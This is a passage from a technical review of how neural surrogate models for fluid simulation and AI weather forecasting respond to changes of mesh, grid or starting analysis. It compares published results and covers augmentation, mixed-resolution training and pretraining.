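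Processing query points independently also saves memory, because the user can split them into batches without changing the result. GNOT and Transolver have to process all the points together, and both ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU when Hagnberger and Niepert ran them on the full meshes of the three larger datasets.

A query-independent surrogate can still depend on the mesh. AB-UPT's query points attend to the anchors and not to one another, so the model is query-independent once the anchors are fixed. But if the anchors come from the simulation mesh, a different mesh changes the anchors and therefore every prediction.

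### Replacing the mesh around a car

SMART takes as input only points from the geometry mesh and settings such as the angle of attack. For SHIFT-SUV, its encoder picks 2,048 of these points at random and refines them in six blocks, each of which also uses 8,192 newly chosen geometry points. The decoder also has six blocks, and in each one the query points cross-attend to the matching encoder block. Training compares predictions with the solver at locations from the simulation mesh, but the network never receives that mesh as a description of the problem.

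Hagnberger and Niepert compared SMART with eight other models on SHIFT-SUV, using 798 cars for training and 200 for testing. They included two versions of AB-UPT. The mesh-dependent version takes its anchors from the simulation mesh, while the mesh-free version takes them from the geometry mesh and a regular grid in the air. They trained every model on random samples of about 16,000 surface points and 16,000 volume points from the simulation meshes.

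The main test replaced the surface points with about 600,000 points based on the design (CAD) mesh and the volume points with about 2 million roughly uniform ones. A second test kept the original mesh points but used only those around the rear of the car, as a designer comparing spoilers might. The table shows the relative L2 error in velocity, averaged over several training runs.

| Model | Needs the simulation mesh | Original points | Uniform points | Rear only |
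|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, mesh-dependent | Yes | 6.57% | 141% | 33.7% |
| GNOT | Yes | 7.19% | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Transolver | Yes | 6.85% | 25.1% | 18.0% |
| AB-UPT, mesh-free | No | 6.42% | 7.35% | 6.27% |
| SMART | No | 6.26% | 5.95% | 5.93% |
| GP-UPT | No | 9.00% | 11.4% | 9.26% |
| OFormer | No | 11.0% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| LNO | No | 18.9% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| GINO | No | 51.6% | 46.9% | 57.5% |

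The two versions of AB-UPT are almost equally accurate on the original points, but on the uniform points the mesh-dependent version has 19 times the error of the mesh-free one. Its error there is above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero velocity everywhere, although it varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points).

The surface pressure error of mesh-dependent AB-UPT likewise rose from 0.018% to 0.117%, while that of the mesh-free version stayed at 0.018%. These percentages are small because the pressures evidently include atmospheric pressure, about 101,000 pascals. An error of 0.117% is about 119 pascals, which is substantial because air at the simulated speed of 30 meters per second adds only about 550 pascals where it comes to rest against the car.

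### How much the test itself adds

Changing the mesh also changed the locations where Hagnberger and Niepert measured the error. Apart from random sampling of the geometry, the mesh-free, query-independent models make the same prediction at a given location in every test, so any change in their errors comes from the new locations. Their errors changed by −9% to +36% on the uniform points. The errors of the mesh-dependent models grew far more than the new locations can explain, increasing 3.7-fold for Transolver, 6.4-fold for GNOT and 21-fold for AB-UPT.

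The number of points is a more serious concern for GNOT and Transolver, which trained on about 32,000 points at a time but received about 2.6 million in the uniform test. The test on simple car shapes showed that extra points alone can raise their errors, even though it less than doubled the number of points. Some of the increase in error for these two models may therefore come from the number of points and not their density. AB-UPT doesn't have this problem because it uses a fixed number of anchors regardless of the number of query points, so its failure is the clearest evidence that the distribution of the input points matters.

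SHIFT-SUV has no solver output on a uniform mesh, so Hagnberger and Niepert moved each uniform point to the nearest point of the simulation mesh and used the solver's value there. This avoids interpolation error but leaves the points only approximately uniform. A truly uniform set would be less like the training meshes, so the approximation probably makes the test easier for the mesh-dependent models, which makes it less of a concern.

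The error metric could exaggerate the largest figures. It divides the error in each of the three velocity components by the size of that component, then averages the results. A uniform set has many more points far from the car, where the air hardly moves sideways or vertically, so a small error in the predicted sideways velocity there can produce a large percentage. The 141% figure therefore doesn't mean that the predicted speed was wrong by 141%.

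The rear-only test uses original mesh points and solver values, so it avoids the reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence about meshing. Mesh-dependent AB-UPT could not have failed this way if its anchors had still covered the whole car, because its queries don't affect one another. Hagnberger and Niepert seem to have drawn the anchors from the rear too. A designer who has the full simulation mesh could avoid the failure by keeping anchors everywhere and querying only the rear. With Transolver or GNOT, they could run the model on points from the whole mesh and discard the predictions for the front.

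Hagnberger and Niepert also configured the models they compared with their own model, SMART. For example, they halved the number of anchors in AB-UPT to save computation. This makes SMART's 2% lead over mesh-free AB-UPT on the original points weak evidence that SMART is better. It matters little for the comparison between the two versions of AB-UPT, because neither is their own model and the two differ mainly in where their anchors come from.

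### Drawing the anchors from the geometry

Alkin, Kurle and colleagues found the same weakness in their own model, AB-UPT. They trained it on the adapted meshes of SHIFT-Wing at Mach 0.85, then gave it an ordinary geometry mesh of the same wings, with triangles of roughly even size. Only the density of the points differed, but the predicted drag and lift became much less accurate.

They then trained the model with surface anchors from the even geometry mesh and volume anchors from a regular grid, using the adapted mesh only for query points. The anchors had no solver values, so the loss compared predictions with the solver only at the query points. Because queries can't influence anchors, the network couldn't use the density of the adapted mesh.

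After this training, Alkin and colleagues obtained accurate drag and lift from the even mesh. The retrained model summed pressures over the same kind of even mesh as before, so the earlier failure did not occur because that mesh was too coarse for the sum, even though it has only about 200,000 surface points, compared with 3 million on the adapted one.

An existing model can also learn to accept a different set of points. In *AB-UPT*, Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025) continued training GP-UPT, a predecessor of AB-UPT, with points spread uniformly over the CAD surface as input. GP-UPT's encoder had previously trained on simulation-mesh points, which are densest around details such as mirrors and wheels. The model's surface-pressure error was 4.97% with the mesh points before the extra training and 4.86% with the uniform points after it. The small improvement may reflect the extra training,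 but the change of input evidently did no harm. The paper doesn't report the original model's error on the uniform points, so the experiment doesn't show how badly it would have handled them without further training.

A surrogate that doesn't need a simulation mesh saves engineers the time it takes to make one. Hagnberger and Niepert cite a meshing time of about 30 minutes for each shape in AhmedML, a dataset of simplified cars. AB-UPT predicts the forces on a new aircraft from its geometry mesh in about 0.6 seconds. If an engineer had to make a simulation mesh first, meshing would take nearly all the time.

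### The cost of leaving out the mesh

Earlier mesh-free models were often less accurate than mesh-dependent ones. On the original SHIFT-SUV points, the velocity errors of GP-UPT, OFormer, LNO and GINO ranged from 9% to 52%, while those of the three mesh-dependent models were near 7%. Accepting arbitrary query points can also reduce accuracy within a single design. On DrivAerML, a set of detailed car simulations, Alkin and colleagues measured an error of 4.34% when GP-UPT predicted pressure only at its encoder's points and 4.97% when it used a decoder for arbitrary points. They found no difference on simpler cars.

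For cars, mesh-free AB-UPT and SMART have closed the gap. On the original points of all three car datasets, both are about as accurate as mesh-dependent AB-UPT or slightly better. Aircraft are harder. These are the velocity errors on SHIFT-Wing, with the adapted mesh supplying the test points:

| Model | Needs the simulation mesh | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | No | 14.7% |
| AB-UPT, mesh-dependent | Yes | 16.1% |
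| Transolver | Yes | 17.8% |
| GNOT | Yes | 18.5% |
| AB-UPT, mesh-free | No | 39.5% |
| GP-UPT | No | 39.9% |
| OFormer | No | 43.3% |
| LNO | No | 46.3% |
| GINO | No | 75.2% |

The three mesh-dependent scores are unattainable in practice, because each test mesh came from a completed simulation of the flow the model was predicting. Mesh-free AB-UPT has more than twice the error of the mesh-dependent version, which fits the idea that an adapted mesh contains useful information about the flow. The difference in surface error is much smaller (0.077% against 0.070%). This may be why Alkin, Kurle and colleagues found that the retrained model worked well, since they judged it by its surface forces.

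Missing mesh information can't fully explain the failures, since SMART also works without it. When Hagnberger and Niepert started SMART's encoder from learned tokens instead of geometry points, the velocity error rose from 14.7% to 36.4%. When every decoder block read from the final encoder block instead of the matching one, the error rose to 35.9%. Either change made SMART nearly as inaccurate as most of the other mesh-free models, so accuracy depends heavily on how a network encodes the shape and passes it to the query points. Mesh-free AB-UPT already starts from geometry points, and its queries read from intermediate layers, so its failure must have another cause. One possibility is that placing 4,096 volume anchors on a regular grid leaves too few near the wing, but no experiment has tested this.

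Hagnberger and Niepert tested SMART with different query points but did not vary the geometry points, from which it learns the shape. SMART picks the geometry points at random from the geometry mesh, so a part of the car with many small triangles supplies more points than an equally large part with a few big ones. "Mesh-free" here means that SMART does not need the simulation mesh. If another design program divided the same car into different triangles, SMART would receive different points, as the radar surrogates did, and its predictions could change.

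## Weather models started from a different analysis

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid. Weather centers make a new analysis every few hours by correcting a recent short forecast with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Most AI weather models learned to predict the next state from the current one using ERA5, one long series of such estimates that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces for past dates.

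ERA5 is released too late for everyday forecasting. The preliminary version has a delay of about five days, and the final one two to three months (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*). Forecasting centers therefore have to start the model from another analysis, such as ECMWF's operational analysis or that of the US Global Forecast System (GFS).

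### One atmosphere, two estimates

Two analyses for the same hour describe the same atmosphere on different grids, which is a representation change. But they are also different estimates of that atmosphere, so any model's forecasts from them should differ somewhat.

*AIFS-SUBS* (2026) lists some differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's current operational analysis. ERA5 comes from an older version of the forecasting system and has a resolution of about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for the operational analysis. ERA5 takes its sea-surface temperatures from an outside source, while the current system updates the ocean together with the atmosphere.

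The two analyses also draw on different observations. ERA5's estimate for noon includes observations from up to nine hours later, which no real-time analysis can have. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on FourCastNet 3 (FCN3), an AI weather model. When FCN3 started from ERA5 fields that included nine hours of later observations instead of only three, its forecasts stayed equally accurate for 3 to 6 hours longer.

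Coarsening the grid of a single analysis is closer to changing only the representation, although it removes any weather too small for the coarse grid.

### How a mismatch grows or fades

AI weather models usually predict a fixed step ahead, often 6 hours, and then take their own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast needs 40 such steps, and a mismatch in the starting field affects all of them. Gupta and colleagues approximate the growth of the error as

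error at time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

Here λ is the atmosphere's own error growth rate, at which errors roughly double each day, and δλ is the extra growth due to faults in the model. If errors double daily, a forecast that starts with twice the error of another is only as accurate on day 3 as the other is on day 4. On a graph, the two error curves have the same shape, but one is shifted sideways by a day.

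If the model instead mishandles the unfamiliar field, its error should jump in the first few steps or grow faster afterward, much as false high frequencies built up in the repeated Navier–Stokes predictions. The shape of the error curve therefore helps distinguish a less accurate start from a distribution shift. At long range, the formula stops working and the choice of starting field hardly matters, because errors level off once the forecast is no better than a guess based on typical weather.

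### Starting from coarse fields

HealDA is a network that turns 24 hours of observations directly into an analysis on a grid of about 1°, or 100 km. Gupta and colleagues used its analyses to start three existing 0.25° models, FCN3, Aurora and FengWu, without retraining them. HealDA's fields are both coarser and less accurate than ERA5, so the researchers also started the models from ERA5 at its full resolution and from ERA5 coarsened to 1° and interpolated back to 0.25°.

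Coarsening alone reduced lead time by less than about 3 hours. Gupta and colleagues scored every forecast on the 1° grid, so this result applies to large-scale weather, not fine detail. Replacing the coarse ERA5 fields with HealDA's reduced lead time by up to 12 to 18 hours for FCN3, about 12 hours for Aurora and 18 to 24 hours for FengWu.

The error curves from the two sources were nearly parallel, and between the first day and about a week, FCN3's errors grew no faster from HealDA than from ERA5. FCN3 also restored the fine detail missing from HealDA's fields. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from HealDA's larger initial error. This roughly fits their estimate that current AI-made analyses have about twice ERA5's error, which by the formula should mean a loss of about a day.

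Unlike the other three models, Pangu-Weather was unstable over its first three 6-hour steps. This happened whether the 1° fields came from HealDA or ERA5, so HealDA's errors can't be the cause. The 24-hour forecast comes from a separate Pangu-Weather network that covers the whole day in one step. That forecast was less unstable but still much less accurate than one started from full-resolution ERA5.

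Gupta and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is Pangu-Weather's Swin Transformer, which applies attention within small windows of the grid and may be sensitive to the unfamiliar inputs. They did not test this, and it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because Aurora is also built around a Swin Transformer.

Pangu-Weather seems to lose less accuracy with a different analysis when that analysis is at full resolution. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) found that the model scored very similarly when started from ERA5 and from ECMWF's operational analysis, even though it had no extra training on the operational analysis. This suggests that the missing detail, or the interpolation back to 0.25°, caused the loss of accuracy. Gradually smoothing a full-resolution field without changing its grid would help separate these two causes.

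### Starting from another center's analysis

Seo and colleagues started five AI models from ERA5, GFS and HealDA fields on 24 dates in 2023. They also developed DADA, a correction for the starting field. The table shows Aurora's root-mean-square error, in meters, for the height at which air pressure is 500 hPa (roughly 5.5 km up), a standard measure of large-scale weather.

| Starting field | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
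|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 6.0 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 79.1 |
| GFS | 12.2 | 24.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
| HealDA | 10.4 | 23.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| GFS with DADA | 6.6 | 19.4 | 62.6 | 82.0 |
| GFS with DADA, no later observations | 9.2 | 22.4 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| HealDA with DADA | 5.3 | 18.1 | 60.7 | 80.6 |

Starting Aurora from GFS instead of ERA5 doubled its error on day 1 but raised it by only 7% on day 9. If the error from the mismatch is unrelated to the error Aurora would have made anyway, the squares of the two add up. The error from the mismatch then grew from about 11 meters on day 1 to about 30 meters on day 9, much more slowly than the rest of the error.

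The day-1 figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Seo and colleagues scored every forecast against ERA5. A forecast started from ERA5 therefore has no initial error, while one started from GFS is counted as wrong wherever the two analyses differ, even if GFS is closer to the truth. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts started from ERA5 with forecasts started from the operational ECMWF analysis. The ERA5 starts did better when scored against ERA5, but neither start was consistently better when scored against the operational analysis. For GraphCast, the comparison also reflects a difference in training, because the version used for operational starts had extra training on operational data.

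A smooth reference can distort scores too. When Gupta and colleagues scored humidity forecasts against HealDA's smoother fields instead of ERA5, every system they tested appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time.

### Adapting the field or the model

DADA changes the starting field and leaves the forecast model alone. For a forecast that starts at time T, it works as follows:

1. Take the GFS or HealDA field for six hours before T and add an adjustment, which is zero at first.
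2. Run the forecast model one step to T and another to six hours after T.
3. Use a second network, trained beforehand on ERA5 fields and real observations, to convert both predicted states into the readings that instruments should have given. Compare these with the actual readings.
4. Change the adjustment to reduce the mismatch, and repeat the process 100 times. The final prediction for T becomes the starting field.

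The new starting field is thus an output of the forecast model itself, which may help to make it compatible with that model.

DADA removed 89% of the day-1 gap between the GFS and ERA5 starts, but it used observations from around six hours after T, which a forecaster at T would not have. Without those observations, it removed 48% of the gap, and by day 9 the error was slightly higher than with no correction. With them, the corrected HealDA start beat ERA5 on day 1, so DADA must do more than make the field resemble ERA5. Seo and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the benefit of a more compatible field from the benefit of later information.

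The alternative is to adapt the model. Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, continued GraphCast's training on two and a half years of Canadian analyses, which took about 37 GPU-days. When started from the Canadian analysis, the adapted model was more accurate than both the original GraphCast and Canada's operational physical forecast. Part of the gain may have come from the recent data, because extra training on ERA5 from the same years also helped. *AIFS-SUBS* notes the drawback that this approach ties the model's skill to the new source of starting fields.

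### Do physical models tolerate the change better?

Physical models are also sensitive to the analysis. In *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran one US physical model from both the ECMWF and the US analyses. They scored the forecasts against a British analysis to avoid favoring either one. Five to seven days ahead, the forecasts started from the ECMWF analysis had significantly lower errors in both hemispheres, about the same as those of ECMWF's own model. This sensitivity is desirable because a better estimate of the atmosphere should give a better forecast.

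With the ECMWF start, however, the model's excess rainfall in the tropics and subtropics was greatest in the first six hours, then quickly settled. Magnusson and colleagues had expected some initial shock because the analysis came from a different model. The shock appeared even though they converted the fields with a purpose-built tool and kept the US values for the land surface.

*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to physical models, AI models and hybrids, which are physical models steered toward an AI model's large-scale forecast. Weather centers contributed ten-day forecasts for 122 dates in 2024, some started from their own analyses and some from ECMWF's. All the physical models had lower errors when started from ECMWF's analyses, and the German model became as accurate as ECMWF's own. But a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory,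 which had almost no average temperature bias when started from its usual analysis, developed a long-lasting warm bias when started from ECMWF's. An unfamiliar analysis can evidently affect a physical model's forecast for days.

The Canadian and US AI models' forecasts for days 3 to 7 also improved when they started from the ECMWF analysis. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that this may be because the analysis resembles the models' training data, which included ERA5 and ECMWF analyses. The German AI model would be a cleaner test because it was trained on a separate German dataset, but its forecasts from the ECMWF analysis are not yet available. There are too few hybrids to support general conclusions.

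These results don't show that physical models tolerate the change better. They also measure forecast error, not how far each forecast moves when the analysis changes. The archive would allow that measurement for Canada, which supplied a physical model and an AI model, each run from both analyses. One could divide the change in the AI forecast by the change in the physical forecast, as in the solver comparison described earlier.

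A low ratio could reflect a flaw in the model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances of different sizes to the starting fields of physical and AI models. Large disturbances grew at similar rates in both. Tiny ones grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physical models, as theory predicts for the atmosphere, but grew slowly in the AI models.

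Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that omit small, fast processes. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, errors grew about eight times too slowly in a network trained only on the slow, large-scale variables. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather's four networks, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With the 1-hour network, tiny disturbances grew almost as they do in a physical model, but forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. An AI model's weak response to tiny changes may therefore partly explain why its forecasts are accurate. The difference between two centers' analyses is probably large enough to behave more like the large disturbances, in which case the Canadian ratio should be close to 1.

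## Augmentation, mixed-resolution training and pretraining

Extra training on Canadian analyses made GraphCast's forecasts from those analyses more accurate. Developers can do the same for meshes and grids by training a surrogate on the representations it will receive in use. The usual method is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training set. A loss that covers only one encoding E(p) of each problem p leaves the output for another encoding E′(p) undetermined. Augmentation adds the missing term:

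‖S_θ(E′(p)) − u′_p‖²

Here u′_p is the label, the correct answer for the new encoding. How much work augmentation takes depends mainly on how developers obtain the label.

### When the old label still applies

A radar response describes a whole object, so it remains correct when the same shape is divided into different triangles. The solver computes a field, such as surface pressure, at the old mesh points, so developers usually have to interpolate its values to the new ones. In one dimension, linear interpolation between points h apart can be wrong by up to h²/8 times the largest magnitude of the second derivative.

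If jitter changes the shape, it also changes the physics, and only a new simulation gives the right label. According to *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one simulation in the DrivAerML car dataset takes up to 61,000 processor-hours.

| Change to the training input | New label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the vertices | Old values in the new order | Free |
| Rotate the whole problem, including the wind | Old field, rotated | Free |
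| Keep a random subset of the points | Old values at those points | Free |
| Remesh a flat-sided object, one output per object | Unchanged | Free |
| Remesh a curved object, one output per object | Nearly unchanged if both meshes are fine | Free, with a small error |
| Remesh, field output | Old field, interpolated | Cheap, with an interpolation error |
| Move vertices so that the shape changes | New solver output | Expensive |

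Surrogates whose query points are separate from the input geometry can avoid the interpolation. Developers remesh only the input geometry and keep the query points where the solver stored its values, so the labels stay exact. The retraining of AB-UPT for aircraft used this method.

Training on more meshes can be effective without new simulations to supply the labels. In the radar experiment, training on all the meshes removed nearly all of the graph network's variation. However, the training and test meshes came from the same few Blender operations, so the network's predictions might still vary on a mesh from another program. Running new simulations, as in Sun's solver-integrated training, instead teaches a surrogate to respond correctly when the physics does change.

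### Random subsets and a penalty on disagreement

Many surrogates already train on random subsets of points, often because a full mesh doesn't fit in memory. Wu and colleagues split large meshes into subsets of 50,000 to 100,000 points for training. They ran the trained network on the whole mesh at once, which was slightly more accurate than joining predictions for separate subsets. DrivAerML, with 160 million points per car, was too large to run at once. Subsampling trains a network not to depend on any particular point, much as RIGNO's edge masking does for connections.

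A plain random subset preserves the relative density of the mesh, though. If 90% of the points lie close to a car, so will about 90% of the subset. This may be why the errors of Transolver, GNOT and mesh-dependent AB-UPT rose several-fold on uniform points despite random subsampling. Developers could vary the density and still use the existing labels by thinning out a different region each time, or by choosing points in proportion to the area or volume they represent.

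Another option is to penalize disagreement between two encodings E and E′ of one input:

loss = ‖S(E) − u‖² + λ‖S(E) − S(E′)‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary augmentation already contains a penalty of this kind. If a and b are the predictions for the two encodings and both have the same correct answer u, then

½‖a − u‖² + ½‖b − u‖² = ‖(a + b)/2 − u‖² + ¼‖a − b‖²

The average error over the two encodings, on the left side, equals the error of the mean prediction plus a quarter of the squared disagreement, on the right. Training on both encodings therefore already penalizes disagreement where u is known. A separate penalty is most useful where u is unknown, because developers can apply it to unsimulated shapes. It has to accompany ordinary training, since a constant output would satisfy it, and it is wrong for jitter that changes the shape. Vaska and colleagues proposed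 such a penalty for pretraining but did not test it.

### Training on several resolutions

For regular grids, the simplest augmentation is to include several resolutions in the training data. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this with Fourier neural operators, using the same three equations and four resolutions as in their earlier tests. Training on a mix of two resolutions generally lowered the error at those two but did not consistently lower it at the others. Training on equal shares of all four lowered the error at every resolution.

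They then reduced the share of fine data. One mixture had 70% of its examples on the coarsest grid and 10% on each of the others. The most economical one had 90% on the coarsest grid and apparently only 2% on the finest. (The printed shares of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1.9, but the reported file sizes for Darcy and Navier–Stokes fit 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.) Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the accuracy of both mixtures as competitive on all the test grids. The economical mixture compares with all-fine training data as follows:

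| Data | Size, all fine | Size, mixture | Training time, all fine | Training time, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 0.54 GB | 0.02 GB | 0.33 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Burgers | 0.34 GB | 0.005 GB | 6.03 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.96 GB | 0.04 GB | 21.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

The size reported for the mixed-resolution Burgers dataset looks too small. In one dimension, even a dataset made entirely of the coarsest grid would take up an eighth of the space of the full-resolution dataset, or about 0.04 GB, unless Sakarvadia and colleagues also dropped time steps or examples. Training time for Burgers hardly fell, which they attribute to the dataset already being small enough for large batches.

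These savings apply only to training. Sakarvadia and colleagues made their coarse examples by keeping every second, fourth or eighth point of a fine solution, so each coarse example still required a fine simulation. Running the solver on a coarse grid would save far more computation, but the solutions would contain more discretization error, which the surrogate would learn.

Models trained on mixed resolutions also reproduced fine detail better than the band-limited models. Mixed training was the only method tested that matched the correct spectrum at both low and high frequencies across the test grids. With every processor tested, a network trained on equal shares of each resolution avoided the errors above frequency 8 that appeared after training on 16 points alone.

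The best mixture depends on the network. DeepONet, which takes its input at a fixed set of points but can give its output anywhere, also benefited from mixed training but needed a more even mixture. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest this is because it must always predict fine outputs from coarse inputs, which is harder.

### How little fine data is enough

Hauck and Zhang give exact errors for mixtures with 5% fine data. Their network works in three steps:

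1. It multiplies the input function by each of a set of learned functions and integrates the products, using quadrature weights. This gives a short list of numbers.
2. An ordinary neural network converts this list into another list, w_1, …, w_q.
3. The output at any point y is Σ w_k φ_k(y), where the φ_k are also learned functions.

The network could fail badly on a grid it wasn't trained on, even though none of its learned weights depend on the grid. For Darcy flow in a triangular domain, a network trained with 17 points per side had an error of more than 2,900% on every finer grid. A network trained with 65 points per side had an error of 2,227% on the 17-point grid.

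Every column in the next table uses 4,096 examples for Navier–Stokes and 2,048 for the other problems. The errors are mean absolute errors relative to the magnitude of the true field, on a test grid of 82 points per side for the Poisson problem and 129 for the others. The Poisson problem is a variant in which distant points affect one another directly.

| Problem | Coarse and fine training grids | All coarse | All fine | 95% coarse, 5% fine |
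|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal Poisson | 18 and 82 | 20.4% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Darcy | 17 and 65 | 2,936% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Navier–Stokes | 17 and 65 | 40.7% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

About 100 fine examples were enough for the Poisson and Darcy problems, and about 200 brought the Navier–Stokes error close to that of all-fine training. The mixtures had 10% to 12% as many data points as the all-fine sets, and Hauck and Zhang expect the computation needed for training to be proportional to that number. Raising the fine share to 30% changed the errors only slightly, to 7.5%, 6.3% and 11.6%. For Darcy flow, the 5% mixture also fixed the failure on the coarse grid, with an error of 8.2% there. As in the experiments of Sakarvadia and colleagues, all the coarse data came from fine solutions.

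Predicting on the fine grid after such training is no longer zero-shot super-resolution, because the training data include that grid. Subedi and Tewari's impossibility example suggests why so few fine examples can be enough. In their example, the signs at the new points can't be determined from the coarse data, but all outputs share the same signs, so a single fine example would reveal them all. Fine detail in real flows is less uniform, but much of what a network has to learn about a finer grid may still be common to all inputs.

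Mixing can also help on grids that are absent from the training data. When Hauck and Zhang trained on the Burgers equation with 51 points, the error was 4.0% on 201 points but 9.4% on 513. The 201-point grid contains all 51 training points, while the 513-point grid contains almost none of them. They define the performance gap as the difference between the average errors on these two types of grid:

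| Training grids | Performance gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 51 | 5.8 |
| 65 | 5.9 |
| 82 | 5.7 |
| 51 and 65 | 3.5 |
| 51, 65 and 82 | 2.2 |

The total number of examples stayed the same and accuracy on the familiar points hardly changed, so the gap shrank because the networks improved at unfamiliar points. On a 344-point grid, which shares very few points with any of the training grids, the error fell from 7.3% after training on two grids to 6.4% after training on three. However, all these grids are evenly spaced. Irregular meshes can differ in many more ways, so a short list of training meshes is less likely to cover them.

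### Augmentation against built-in symmetry

Instead of using augmentation, developers can build rotational symmetry into the network. Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Symmetry in the Wild*, using one dataset of simulated cars and three of blood vessels. They built AB-GATr, an equivariant version of AB-UPT. Its main features are lists of 16 numbers that represent geometric objects such as points and directions, and its layers combine these lists only in ways that respect rotations, shifts and reflections.

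The table shows median relative L2 errors for AB-UPT, AB-UPT trained with random rotations, and AB-GATr. In the rotated tests, the correct flow rotates with the shape.

| Data and output | AB-UPT, original | AB-UPT, rotated | With augmentation, original | With augmentation, rotated | AB-GATr, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, pressure | 5.30% | 103% | 6.23% | 6.22% | 6.31% |
| Cars, velocity | 1.31% | 147% | 2.38% | 2.35% | 2.19% |
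| Coronary arteries, velocity | 2.02% | 96.7% | 1.37% | 1.35% | 0.98% |
| Brain aneurysms, velocity | 25.5% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Aortic aneurysms, velocity | 57.5% | 109% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 39.0% |

The cars all face the same way, and plain AB-UPT can exploit this. Augmentation and built-in symmetry both remove that advantage, because the network must then infer from the shape which end is the front. On the original cars, augmentation raised the velocity error by 82% and built-in symmetry raised it by 67%. If the only concern is that some files use a different orientation, rotating each car to the standard orientation before running plain AB-UPT would probably be better.

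For blood vessels, both remedies improved accuracy even in the original orientation. Augmentation halved the error on brain aneurysms, although those vessels already point in all directions. The training set has 8,495 examples, but each vessel appears in only one orientation, which was evidently not enough for plain AB-UPT.

AB-GATr's velocity errors on the vessels were 15% to 28% lower than those of augmented AB-UPT. Rygiel and colleagues state in their abstract that built-in symmetry reliably beats augmentation on all the benchmarks, but augmentation was slightly better for car pressure. AB-GATr also differs from AB-UPT in how it represents geometry, not just in its symmetry. LaB-GATr, another equivariant network in the study, had a higher error than augmented AB-UPT in predicting the friction of blood on the aorta's wall (47.3% against 44.6%).

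More training might narrow the difference between augmented and equivariant networks. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which augmented networks caught up, given enough data and training. It also finds that turbulent flows themselves provide some augmentation, because they contain similar motions in many directions. Explicit augmentation reduced the remaining symmetry error, especially when the training flows had a strong preferred direction.

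Augmentation can fail abruptly outside the range it covers. Rygiel and colleagues trained AB-UPT on cars rotated by different maximum angles and measured the pressure error:

| Largest rotation in training | Test 0° | Test up to 5° | Test up to 15° | Test up to 30° | Test up to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.30% | 16.5% | 50.3% | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| 5° | 5.49% | 5.54% | 12.4% | 48.7% | 91.3% |
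| 15° | 5.62% | 5.61% | 5.63% | 8.31% | 1,534% |
| 30° | 5.77% | 5.79% | 5.79% | 5.82% | 122% |

Rotating the cars by up to 5° tripled the error of the network trained without augmentation. Training on rotations of that size removed nearly all of the increase and barely affected accuracy on the original cars. But the network trained on rotations up to 15° did far worse at 60° than the one trained without augmentation. Developers can at least check whether the training range is wide enough for rotations, because three angles describe any rotation, but there is no similarly short list of parameters for all the ways to mesh a car.

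Adding a neural network to a solver can also introduce the problem. *A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (2026) describes a rotation-equivariant solver that lost this property when a network supplied part of the solution. Rotating the domain by 90 degrees made the combined method fail. Rotation augmentation made it more robust but slowed both training and prediction. The later experiments omitted augmentation because the main flow always had the same direction.

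### What pretraining could teach

Pretraining can use shapes that nobody has simulated, so it avoids the labeling problem. But rebuilding meshes, the more successful task in the radar experiment, requires a network to encode the triangles as well as the shape.

A target that depends only on the shape would avoid this drawback. For example, a network could predict the distance from a query point to the nearest surface of a mesh. The correct distance is the same for every mesh of a flat-sided object, and nearly the same for fine meshes of a curved one. Training on several meshes of each object would therefore favor networks whose output does not depend on how the surface is divided into triangles. However, a network can learn to predict these distances exactly without learning anything about how air flows around a car. Wu and colleagues found that pretraining on geometry alone can even do harm.

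### GeoPT

Wu and colleagues pretrained Transolver on 13,463 cars, aircraft and ships from ShapeNet. In the geometry-only version, the network predicts the vector distance of each point, an arrow from the point to the nearest part of the surface. Their own method, GeoPT, adds synthetic motion:

1. Choose 32,768 points in a box around the shape and 4,096 on its surface.
2. Give each point a random velocity.
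3. Move each point in a straight line at that velocity, and stop it if it hits the surface.
4. Train the network to predict the vector distance at the start and after each of two steps, from the starting positions, the velocities and the shape.

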